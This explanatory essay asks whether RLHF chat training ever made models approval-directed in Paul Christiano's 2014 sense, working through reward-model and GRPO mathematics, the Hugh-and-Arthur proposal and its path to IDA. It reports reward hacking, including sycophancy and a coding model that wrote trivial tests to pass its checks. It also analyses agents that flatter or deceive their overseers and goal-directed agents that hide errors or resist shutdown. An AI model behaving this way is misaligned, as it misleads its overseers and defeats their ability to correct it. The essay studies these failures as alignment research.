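# Whether RLHF chat training was ever approval-directed in the original sense

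## RLHF, outcome-based training and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score well on that prediction. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which simply continued whatever text it received, into the instruction-following InstructGPT models of 2022. Developers then used it to train ChatGPT and most of the chat models that followed. Since late 2024 they have added a great deal of outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards an attempt for its result, such as a correct final answer in mathematics or a program that passes its tests. This method is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in the technical literature.

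Both kinds of training can be compared to "approval-directed agents", which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 as a safer alternative to machines that pursue goals. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer, the person whose ratings guide it, would rate each available action after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* contains the text of his proposal.

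Comparing the proposal with the history makes it seem plausible that RLHF made chat models approval-directed and that outcome-based training has since abandoned that design. If this claim is right, the industry once used a safety proposal in its main products and gave it up for better results in mathematics and code. If RLHF never made chat models approval-directed, there was no such design to give up, and any concerns about outcome-based training need to be described in some other way.

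A model that people trained with approval does not necessarily act on approval. In August 2024, weeks before OpenAI released its first outcome-trained reasoning model, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward in RLHF "just a vibe check" because it measures what looks good to human raters, not whether the problem is solved correctly. His description makes it easy to believe that RLHF is about approval and outcome-based training is about something else. Seeing where training with approval and acting on it could differ requires some understanding of the mechanics.

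### Policy, reward and episode

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Researchers call the model a policy when they think of it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation.

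A reward is a number that training assigns to the policy's output. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. An episode is one run, from a starting situation to the point where the run has stopped and its rewards have been assigned. For a chess program, an episode would be a game. For a chat model in RLHF, it is usually one prompt and one response, with a single reward at the end.

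### One prompt through RLHF

Some prompts have no definitive right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Nathan Lambert, gives the example "Explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics". Somebody has to judge whether a response is clear, accurate, complete and helpful. The pipeline that became standard for doing this at scale comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the starting model.

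The starting model then writes several responses to the opportunity-cost prompt. They differ because the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A contractor ranks between four and nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says contractors rank responses instead of scoring each one because scores are inconsistent, and choosing between two outputs is easier to do consistently.

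These verdicts train the reward model, a language model altered so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the score. Ouyang and colleagues trained it to make the following quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = \underset{\text{prompts}}{\text{average}}\;\left[\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs}} -\ln \sigma\big(s_w - s_l\big)\right]$$

In each pair, $s_w$ is the score of the response the contractor preferred and $s_l$ is the score of the other. A score is written in full as $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\theta$ denotes the reward model's adjustable parameters. The contractor ranked $K$ responses, which form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. The sum runs over those pairs, and dividing by their number keeps a prompt with nine responses from outweighing a prompt with four. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to one between 0 and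 1, which here is the reward model's probability that a person would choose $y_w$. The logarithm is natural.

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a contractor prefers A is $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. If the contractor did prefer A, this pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the contractor preferred B, it adds 1.31, and training shifts the parameters to bring the two scores closer together or reverse their order. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point, which they did by shifting the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. A score rates a response only relative to others, and the comparisons used in training do not record whether the contractor thought any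 of the responses were good.

In the last stage the policy itself changes. Leaving out a term I come to below would be the usual shortcut, so here is the core of the objective that training tries to make large:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,\,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The policy being trained is $\pi_\phi$, where $\phi$ denotes its adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The starting model, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, comes from supervised fine-tuning and stays fixed. $D_{\pi_\phi}$ means that the pairs come from drawing a prompt and sampling a response from the current policy. The term after the minus sign penalizes drift from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

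Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and a response scores 1.2. If the policy has made that response ten times as probable as it was under the starting model, the penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 0.23, and the response is worth 0.97. If the policy had made it a thousand times as probable, the penalty would be 0.69 and the response would be worth 0.51, less than a response that scores 0.6 at its original probability. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a policy that optimises too hard against a reward model exploits the model's errors. In their main version they also added a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text well, which limited the damage to its other abilities.

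*Deep Learning for Physicists* explains that the update has the same form as training a model to imitate a text, except that the text is the policy's own response and the reward sets its weight. The update pushes the policy strongly towards repeating a high-scoring explanation of opportunity cost, for example. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the contractors' judgements reached the policy only through the reward model. Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

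### One mathematics problem through outcome-based training

As a contrasting example, Lambert uses the sum of the prime numbers below 20, which is 77. Contractors don't need to compare responses, because a few lines of code can extract the final number from each one and check it. A verifier is such a program, or the reference answer it relies on, used to determine whether a result counts as correct. The reward is 1 if the number matches and 0 otherwise, however the response arrived at it. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's code against a set of tests.

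The policy makes several attempts at the same question. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, drew 16 per question for the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025); eight will keep the arithmetic small. Suppose two attempts reach 77 and six go wrong, some by forgetting that 2 is prime and others by counting 1. Training then compares each attempt with its group, using a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization:

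$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of attempts, $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards are spread. The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's advantage. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula for rewards of 1 and 0. With two correct attempts out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

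| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

Training most strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard question. When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group gives no information about which attempt to prefer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters out such groups for that reason.

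In the outcome version of the method that *DeepSeekMath* describes, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If an attempt drops the 2 but still reaches 77 through an addition error of exactly two, all of it, including the errors, is therefore reinforced as much as a clean calculation. The method relies on the fact that, over many questions, sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than lucky errors do. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by rewarding correct answers and a prescribed layout, without constraining the content of its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

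Outcome-based training keeps more of RLHF than the claim suggests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the change as replacing the reward model with a verifier while leaving the reinforcement-learning stage as it was. Comparing responses within a group doesn't distinguish the two either, since *DeepSeekMath* first ran that method with scores from a learned reward model. So the second half of the claim depends on whether RLHF was approval-directed because its reward came from humans, if it was approval-directed at all.

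### Reward hacking and the shift of 2024–2025

Part of the case for verifiers was that reward models are easy to exploit. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as an agent earning a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Its example from RLHF is sycophancy, in which raters reward a chat model for telling users what they probably want to hear. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning tasks partly because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

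Verifiers can fail too. Lambert considers models robust to this kind of over-optimisation in mathematics and code, which is plausible when the developer has the correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues set up a coding task in which the model first wrote the tests and then wrote the program that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write valid tests that all had the same correct output, so a trivial program would pass. Its measured reward rose, but it performed poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The experiment was built to show the problem, but it suggests that a verifier is no more trustworthy than the process that produced its tests.

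OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model produced by large-scale outcome-based training, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Most other developers adopted the approach during 2025, though Lambert notes that the resulting models still use large amounts of RLHF. One reason, which Karpathy had already pointed out, is that nobody has an objective reward for summarising an article.

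### Four questions about chat training

Whether any of this training was approval-directed in Christiano's sense comes down to four questions.

1. What counts as one action? An overseer in the 2014 proposal rates actions, and a chat model's output can be cut into tokens, whole responses or entire conversations.
2. When does the rating happen? A rater may judge an action on how good it looks in advance, or wait to see what it led to.
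3. Whose judgement does the rating record? The proposal asks for the opinion an overseer would reach after long consideration, and a contractor working through a queue of comparisons may supply something quite different.
4. How does the rating affect what the model does? It can shape the policy during training and then drop out of the picture, or the agent can consult a prediction of it each time it acts.

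The fourth question is the easiest to miss, because both arrangements can produce behaviour that people like. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, draws on the researcher Abram Demski to show why it matters. An agent that maximises the output of a human evaluation can gain by deceiving the evaluator, whereas one that uses the evaluator's present judgement to assess its plans would reject a plan to deceive because it would score low.

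## What the 2014 proposal of approval-directed agents required

Christiano published the proposal on 1 December 2014 and explained it through two characters: Hugh, a human overseer, and Arthur, an artificial agent that acts for him. In symbols, Arthur's two-step procedure of estimating Hugh's ratings and then taking the highest-rated action is

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;E[\,R_{\text{Hugh}}(a)\,]$$

Here $R_{\text{Hugh}}(a)$ is Hugh's considered rating of action $a$, meaning the rating he would give with ample time and help. Arthur cannot be sure what that rating would be, so $E$ averages over the possible ratings, weighted by probability, and "arg max" picks the action with the highest average. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 70% chance that Hugh would rate an action 0.9 and a 30% chance that he would rate it 0.2. The expected rating is 0.69, so Arthur chooses this action over one he is certain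 Hugh would rate 0.65.

Most work on AI safety at the time assumed that advanced machines would be goal-directed and focused on how to give them acceptable goals. A goal-directed agent predicts the results of each action and takes the one that best serves its goal. Arthur also maximises something, but Arthur's choice depends on how Hugh rates the actions available at that moment, rather than on a ranking of outcomes, which may lie far in the future.

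In his post on Arbital, Christiano acknowledges that an optimal chess player makes good moves, whereas Arthur makes moves that Hugh would think are good. The lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities therefore limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Suppose the best move is a queen sacrifice that pays off twenty moves later. Arthur won't play it if Hugh would reject it even after long study, or if Arthur fails to predict that Hugh would see the point.

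Hugh could apparently make decisions of that quality himself, but Christiano argues that Arthur is still useful because Hugh's rating is hypothetical. Arthur acts on a prediction of what Hugh would say, so the real Hugh can oversee many such agents while he relaxes. The imagined Hugh can also use resources that would be impractical for every real decision. He may think for a very long time, run powerful computers, call on many assistants or even have the benefit of hindsight.

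Hugh can also rate very small decisions. A chess program spends most of its effort deciding which lines of play to explore, and Hugh could rate those decisions instead of the final moves. Christiano thought that if Arthur made billions of small decisions a second and the imagined Hugh considered each one in depth, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. Hugh's limits apply to each decision he rates, but many well-judged small decisions can add up to a move he would never have found.

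Finally, the overseer can improve. Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, help him rate actions, or oversee a more capable successor. Christiano expected people to start with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthen both together.

### Three ways to build Arthur

Christiano assumed that some black box did the difficult thinking and asked how a programmer could turn it into Arthur, his example of an approval-directed agent. He didn't claim to know what a sophisticated AI would look like.

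In the easy case, the system can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The programmer asks it how Hugh, the overseer, would score a proposed action from 0 to 1 if he understood what was going on and had a few hours to decide. The system repeats this prediction for every available action, and Arthur, the agent, takes the one with the highest expected score. The programmer can replace Hugh with a more capable overseer just by rewriting the question.

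At the opposite extreme is a system that handles only perfectly precise statements, such as the statement that a certain algorithm returns a certain output. "Hugh" and "considered at length" would then need mathematical definitions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, had already specified a goal for an AI with this kind of precision, though he did not regard it as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling one. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* contains a related attempt, in which he defines the judgement itself. A person receives a question $Q$ and spends a few days on it with a computer, friends, experiments and one unusual tool, a function $J$ that instantly answers any other question. Write $R^{J}(Q)$ for the answer the person finally gives. $J$ counts as the person's considered judgement if it already returns the answers that the person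 would reach with its help:

$$J(Q)=R^{J}(Q)\quad\text{for every question }Q$$

The definition is circular, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one function satisfies it if the function may give random answers. Such a function can also produce judgements far better than the person's own. To find out whether White wins from a chess position, the person asks $J$ about the position after each possible move. Those answers depend on answers about later positions, until the game reaches a checkmate that anyone can recognise. Someone who plays chess badly could therefore have perfect considered judgement about it.

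To approximate $J$, Christiano would use a powerful predictor with a log of earlier questions and answers. The machine queries the predictor about what it should do and acts on the predicted reply. About 1% of the time, a real person works through a question and adds the answer to the log, which keeps the predictions tied to what people actually conclude. He saw at least one way this could go badly wrong, since the equation might also have a solution in which every answer is a kind of virus, a text that makes its reader repeat it as the answer to the next question. In 2014 he was hesitant about such definitions, but he was encouraged that they made any progress on so extreme a case.

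Learning from examples worried him more, and it's the version closest to ordinary machine learning. Here the black box can only look at labelled cases and predict the label of a new one, so the examples have to define Hugh's approval. Arthur keeps a running prediction of its own future observations and of Hugh's ratings. At time step $T$ it picks

$$a_T=\arg\max_{a}\;E[\,\text{approval}_T(a)\,]$$

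where $\text{approval}_T(a)$ is the rating that Hugh would enter for action $a$ at that step. Arthur then advances its clock and records what its sensors show. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any time step, including an action that Arthur didn't take, or he may enter nothing. Arthur updates its predictions and continues.

Christiano compared this agent with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the total reward it will receive. A clever AIXI has a reason to manipulate whoever assigns the reward. He said Arthur would not try to do this, and an example adapted from one he gave a reader shows why. Suppose Hugh would rate an honest report 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5. If Arthur flatters him, his mood improves and he raises both ratings by 0.2, to 0.8 and 0.7. An agent that maximises the rating it receives compares 0.6 for honesty with 0.7 for flattery, and flatters. Arthur instead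 forecasts Hugh's mood once and compares both reports assuming that mood. Honesty rates 0.1 higher in either mood, so Arthur is honest. This comparison requires Hugh to be able to rate actions that never happened.

The protection is incomplete because Arthur's prediction that it will flatter Hugh can lead it to do so. Suppose Hugh normally rates honesty 0.9 and flattery 0.1, but would swap those ratings after being flattered. If Arthur puts probability $p$ on ending up flattering him, honesty has an expected rating of $0.9-0.8p$ and flattery $0.1+0.8p$, so Arthur chooses flattery whenever $p$ is above one half. Christiano acknowledged that the rule depends on Arthur's predictions of its own behaviour, and he described a worse case in which an outsider gets to enter false ratings because Arthur has already begun to act on the expectation of them. He thought the approach promising but wouldn't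 have used it where the stakes were high.

### How Hugh should rate a risky bridge

All three versions leave open how Hugh should rate actions. If Arthur could predict Hugh's ratings exactly, Hugh would only need to give the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, since Arthur would then carry out his instructions. When Arthur is uncertain about the ratings, this rating scheme can be disastrous.

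In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose the alternative is a half-hour detour. If Hugh gives a 1 to whichever action is in fact best and a 0 to the other, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so it crosses. The ratings don't reflect how much worse a collapse is than losing half an hour.

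Christiano proposed two changes, and thought Hugh should probably make both. Hugh can give the rating of 1 to the action that is best given what Arthur knows beforehand, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He can also make the ratings proportional to what is at stake. Suppose a collapse is 1,000 times as bad as the detour. On a scale where a safe crossing rates 1 and a collapse rates 0, the detour rates 0.999.

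| How Hugh rates | Expected rating of crossing | Expected rating of the detour | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best, 0 for the other | 0.99 | 0.01 | Cross |
| 1 for the action that is best given what Arthur knows, 0 for the other | 0 | 1 | Detour |
| In proportion to the stakes | 0.99 | 0.999 | Detour |

With proportional ratings, Arthur takes the detour whenever a collapse is more than 100 times as bad as the inconvenience. If the collapse were only 20 times as bad, the detour would rate 0.95 and Arthur would reasonably cross.

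The example also qualifies the claim about the lesser of two abilities. Arthur on its own would have avoided the bridge, given the stakes, and Hugh on his own would have crossed only if it was safe. Under the naive ratings, Arthur drives across without knowing whether it is safe, which is worse than what either would have done alone. So the quality of Arthur's decisions depends on how Hugh expresses his judgement as well as how good it is.

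### Failing gracefully and avoiding lock-in

Christiano hoped that mistakes in an approval-directed design would be mild. If Hugh, the overseer, were apathetic and considered proposed actions only superficially, Arthur, the agent, would do sloppy work rather than energetically pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Hugh would soon notice unless he had approved of actions that hid the problem. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to conceal the error, because people who find it will try to correct it. The result is also mild if Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected: some of its intelligence is wasted, and Hugh can fix that by trial and error.

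Christiano saw an exception, which was that Hugh might accidentally specify a different intelligent overseer with its own aims. That overseer would approve of whatever looked reasonable to Hugh, since otherwise Hugh would find the fault and end its influence. Arthur would then have reason to deceive Hugh. Christiano thought this unlikely because a botched description of Hugh would probably not describe another mind of equal ability.

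The other main advantage is that designers make far fewer decisions that are hard to reverse. A goal-directed agent may be unable to repair a wrong goal, a bad decision theory or a mistaken attitude to infinite quantities, because it uses the faulty part to judge the repair. When something unforeseen happens, Arthur does what Hugh would most approve of, so its designers don't need to have decided the matter in advance. If Hugh approves, Arthur can even change its reasoning, its way of making decisions or its overseer. A goal-directed agent usually wants to keep its goal, but Arthur stays approval-directed only as long as Hugh would rate that highly. This makes errors easier to reverse, although Hugh could also mistakenly approve a change that removes this safeguard.

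The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for describing what is good by describing how to find out. Christiano saw approval-direction as a practical form of this idea. An overseer who judges outcomes must in principle be able to evaluate the whole future of the universe, which is far more than anyone needs to do to supervise the first agents people build.

The claim that approval-directed agents fail gracefully is most convincing when Arthur has few actions to choose from. A very large set may contain an action that Hugh would rate highly only because he misunderstands it, and a rule that always selects the highest-rated action will tend to select that one. Christiano conceded this and proposed applying approval to the thinking that comes before the action.

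### Approval of the steps inside the agent

Arthur has to reason to predict Hugh's ratings, and that reasoning could itself be goal-directed. For example, it might perform a calculation because the result will help it predict Hugh. In the post on Arbital, Christiano proposes instead that Arthur perform the calculation because Hugh would rate performing it highly. An agent built this way is internally approval-directed.

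The distinction matters most when Hugh's ratings contain mistakes. If a misleading progress report would earn a higher rating than an accurate one, an agent that only maximises the rating of its final output has an incentive to look for misleading reports. An internally approval-directed agent would first have to search for ways to mislead Hugh, and he would rate that step badly even if the resulting report would fool him. This safeguard works only if Hugh can tell what the step is for. Christiano suggested giving him enough time to understand Arthur's thoughts, or approving only internal changes that keep those thoughts understandable.

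An approval-directed agent cannot consult Hugh's predicted opinion before every operation. Predicting his opinion takes further operations, such as moving numbers between registers, and each of those would need its own prediction, without end. Christiano answered that any agent, including a goal-directed one, at some level just follows its program or a simple heuristic. A designer or a learning process may have selected the heuristic because it tends to produce approved actions, but the agent follows it without reasoning about approval.

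Christiano gave an example from his own programming. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation, using a crude heuristic that performed poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label. The function would then use that prediction each time it ran, and request more labels from him when the prediction was uncertain. This is approval-direction on a very small scale, and a programmer could have built it in an afternoon in 2014.

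Christiano was less sure about larger systems. He raised three concerns at the end of the post and thought the most important was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He was cautiously optimistic about the other two, which were whether a useful agent would need an extremely powerful overseer and whether examples alone could define approval. He also warned that it would be difficult to produce an approval-directed agent by searching over candidate agents and treating them as black boxes.

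### The follow-up of November 2015

Christiano returned to the design about a year later in *Abstract approval-direction*, dated 28 November 2015 and available on Arbital. The text drops Hugh and Arthur and reduces the proposal to choosing the action $a$ that maximises $V(a)$, where $V(a)$ is how good the human operator would consider that action on reflection. He compared this with an agent that maximises a utility function $U$, which assigns values to outcomes.

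An agent that maximises $U$ could lock in a bad theory of rational choice, so its designers need a sound one. With $V$, they can leave many questions about rational choice open, because the operator would reject an action that followed from an obviously bad theory. The same reasoning applies to corrigibility, which means accepting correction from the people in charge. Suppose the operator firmly tells an agent to turn itself off, and the agent calculates that it could serve the operator better by staying on. An agent that maximises $V$ still shuts down if the operator would rate shutting down higher. Christiano admitted that this doesn't explain how a machine should reason about its own possible mistakes, because it leaves that problem to the operator.

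Christiano's most consequential claim in the follow-up is that to judge an action well enough to guide an AI, the overseer needs to know what the AI knows "and nothing more". Judging a possible future on reflection, by contrast, might require a person to become far wiser than anyone now alive. Christiano illustrates the claim with an AI that must choose between two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond.

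Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes, A or B, and the AI's evidence makes A 70% likely. An overseer with the same evidence would rate opening A above opening B, so the AI predicts this and opens A. If the overseer has instead looked inside both boxes, the AI still doesn't know what the overseer saw. It puts a 70% chance on A getting the higher rating and opens A again, so the overseer's extra knowledge makes no difference. But an overseer who knew less than the AI could lead it to a worse choice. If the overseer had missed a clue that the AI noticed, and so thought B more likely, the AI would open B and find the diamond only 30% of the time.

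In the bridge case, the overseer's additional knowledge did harm because Arthur had to guess at verdicts that did not account for the stakes. An overseer who knew only what Arthur knew would have to weigh the 1% risk himself. He would then favor the action that is best given what is known in advance, as Christiano had recommended.

If the overseer needs only the AI's own knowledge, people can actually carry out the reflection, with AI systems helping them understand what the agent understands. Their verdicts can then be used for supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. Christiano said this took the approach from the very speculative to "something we could literally build today". But the reflection would last perhaps a week instead of being a long hypothetical process, and it was an open question whether that would leave people well enough informed. An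 agent that tried to maximise the scores people gave might also propose actions that distorted a person's judgement as soon as the person looked at them.

Christiano became less strict about an agent's internal decisions. He compared two standards for them. Under the first, each decision $i$ has its own function, $V_i$, which ranks the internal actions available at that point. Under the second, every internal decision aims only to produce a final action with a high $V(a)$. He preferred separate functions where designers could implement them, but he didn't think the second standard was really a problem, since $V$ would give bad final actions low scores.

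### Five tests for a system trained on approval

The two posts together provide five tests. In the table, "essential" means an agent without the feature does not meet Christiano's definition. "Preferable" means he recommended the feature but would still call an agent without it approval-directed, and "optional" means he left the matter open.

| Test | Standing | What the agent needs in order to pass |
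|---|---|---|
| Choice action by action | Essential | It chooses each action for that action's own rating, and not for rewards that later actions may earn |
| A considered rating | Essential, though the amount of consideration is open | The rating it aims for is the one the overseer would give with ample time and help |
| An overseer who can be strengthened | Optional for a weak agent, necessary for a strong one | The overseer can gain time, tools and assistants as the agent improves |
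| A decision rule that consults predicted approval | Essential | It estimates how the overseer would rate the alternatives and acts on the estimates |
| Approval-direction of internal steps | Preferable | The overseer would also approve of the reasoning that leads to the action |

Christiano never specified how large an action is. It could be a chess move or one step in the search for a move. Choosing actions one at a time therefore limits what can count in favour of an action, but it doesn't determine how much behaviour a single rating covers.

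Consideration is a matter of degree. He still described an agent with an apathetic overseer as approval-directed, though badly specified, so a hurried rating may produce a poor approval-directed agent rather than a different kind of agent. He also thought too much consideration was dangerous. A person who reflected for an extremely long time might stop caring about the real world or decide that it was a simulation, so he favoured a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. For a strong agent, the two-box argument sets a clearer requirement than any number of hours, because an overseer who knows less than the agent can steer it to the wrong box.

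Timing is not one of the tests, because the 2014 post allows Hugh to use hindsight. However, this is not settled. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, notes that Christiano gave no formal definition and infers from one of his comments that he considered it crucial that the overseer look only at the action, not its consequences.

Oesterheld uses a broader definition, on which an approval-directed agent is any agent that chooses actions to maximise the score it receives from an overseer. He intends it to model reinforcement learning in general, with the reward function as the overseer. This suits his aim of working out what decision theory such an agent follows. But a program that checks sums would also count as an overseer, so an agent would still fit the definition after a switch from human ratings to a verifier. Christiano's narrower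 version makes the historical question worth asking, because it requires a person's considered opinion and an agent that acts on a prediction of it.

Christiano's 2014 proposal is least exact about the requirement that the agent act on a prediction of approval. His two-step procedure plainly includes this requirement, but he also allowed the agent to follow heuristics that had been selected for producing approved actions, without considering approval at the time. He allowed this for low-level operations, such as moving data between registers, and didn't say how far it could extend to higher-level ones. If a whole trained network can count as a heuristic, the requirement excludes almost nothing that people have trained with approval. But if heuristics have to be small, the agent must at some point compare its options by how the overseer would rate them.

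## How the proposal led to RLHF, and what Christiano said of the link

Christiano later changed his mind about his 2014 warning on black boxes, which would otherwise seem to rule out chat training as a source of approval-directed agents. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts billions of numbers to improve a score, and the people running it see the resulting behaviour much more clearly than the reasoning behind it. In a note he added to the post, apparently by 2016, he said powerful black-box search or gradient descent could probably produce approval-directed agents. He had also come to think people could aim the proposal at systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent. Of his three versions of Arthur, the closest match to such systems was the one that learned from examples, which had worried him.

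### A training scheme with occasional scores

In 2015 Christiano began to turn the thought experiment into a training method. His concrete version assumes a powerful reinforcement-learning algorithm. Whenever the system has to act, a learner proposes an action, and the system usually takes it. Occasionally the system instead sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1. Training adjusts the learner so that its proposals score as highly as possible.

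If the operator reviews one action in a hundred, about 100 out of 10,000 actions receive a score. The other 9,900 bring the learner neither reward nor penalty. It has no separate incentive for those, so it chooses every action as if it will be scored. Because reviews are rare, the operator can spend a long time on each. Christiano stressed that a programmer could write this code immediately, although he didn't expect existing learning algorithms to do well at it.

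The 2015 scheme differs from the 2014 decision rule in a way that matters for chat models. In the 2014 version, Arthur estimated how Hugh would rate each available action and compared the estimates. The 2015 learner only has to produce an action. It may predict ratings internally, but it doesn't have to, because past scores have already shaped what it proposes. Christiano still presented this as a design for approval-directed agents, so he was willing to use the term for an agent trained on human approval, at least if the operator has the right kind of help.

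That help was essential to the scheme. The operator could consult other approval-directed agents to find faults in a proposal, and a second learner could rebut the first one's case for it. Christiano's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* explains where such assistants would come from. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still. In practice, Hugh consults Arthur while rating Arthur's actions, and also oversees the Arthur he consults. Hugh gives real ratings some of the time, and the system uses them to train a model of his judgements. RLHF's reward model does much the same job, but it learns from people who usually work without help from an assistant like Arthur.

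Christiano expected the need for human understanding to hurt performance. In his example, training a drone on how well it flies is much easier than getting it to explain to an operator why a particular motor command is right. He suggested that where good feedback on results is available, the operator can avoid this problem by letting the system attempt the task and then judging how it did. So even in 2015, he allowed some scores to come after the result.

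### Ratings or goals

Some researchers thought training on approval was needlessly hard. Machines can get plenty of data about which actions lead to which outcomes, but people can rate only a few of an AI's decisions. An alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people value from how they behave.

Christiano replied that the two methods complement each other. Someone who had to earn the approval of alien overseers would sensibly watch them, work out what they seem to value and help them get it. An approval-directed agent can do the same, and it can set an inferred goal aside when it predicts that the overseer would object to the consequences. It needs only enough ratings to confirm a few general hypotheses, such as that overseers approve of actions that lead to what they want. InstructGPT fits this prediction fairly well, since the judgements of about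 40 contractors were enough to redirect a model that had already learned a lot about people from text.

The reply also makes approval-directed agents harder to recognise. An agent that pursues people's goals because doing so earns approval will mostly behave like an agent that has those goals itself. The two behave differently only when the overseer would disapprove of some way of pursuing the goals.

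### One round of amplification and distillation

A single unaided person cannot oversee an agent that knows much more than people do. In 2016 Christiano proposed a design called ALBA, whose training process includes strengthening the overseer. He developed the idea into iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Byrnes describes IDA as the supposed path to building approval-directed agents, but doubts that it would work well.

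Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) explains the method through a personal assistant that is meant to become better at the job than any human. One round, starting from a human overseer $H$, goes like this:

1. $H$ trains a first model, $A_0$, to do an assistant's work the way $H$ would, for example by imitation. $A_0$ has no new abilities, but it is fast and $H$ can run many copies of it.
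2. $H$ takes on a client's requests and delegates parts of them. One copy of $A_0$ finds a time for the client's team meetings, another chooses lunch and another balances the budget. $H$ combines their answers. This is amplification: the group is slower and more expensive than $A_0$ alone, but it makes better decisions.
3. Training produces a new model, $A_1$, that quickly reproduces what the whole group would have decided. This is distillation.
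4. $H$ replaces the copies of $A_0$ with copies of $A_1$, and the next round begins.

In symbols, each round computes

$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H,A_n)\big)$$

A commenter on Cotra's post used a simple example to show how the overseer grows. If $A_0$ is useless and $H$ always works with two copies of the current model, then $A_1$ imitates one person, $A_2$ imitates a team of three, and $A_n$ imitates a team of $2^n-1$. After ten rounds the team has 1,023 members, though only one real person takes part at a time. This count optimistically assumes that distillation loses nothing.

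Cotra compares IDA with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go. Its neural network suggested moves, a search used those suggestions to find better moves, and the network then learned to predict the search's results. In IDA, a person directing copies of the model takes the place of the search.

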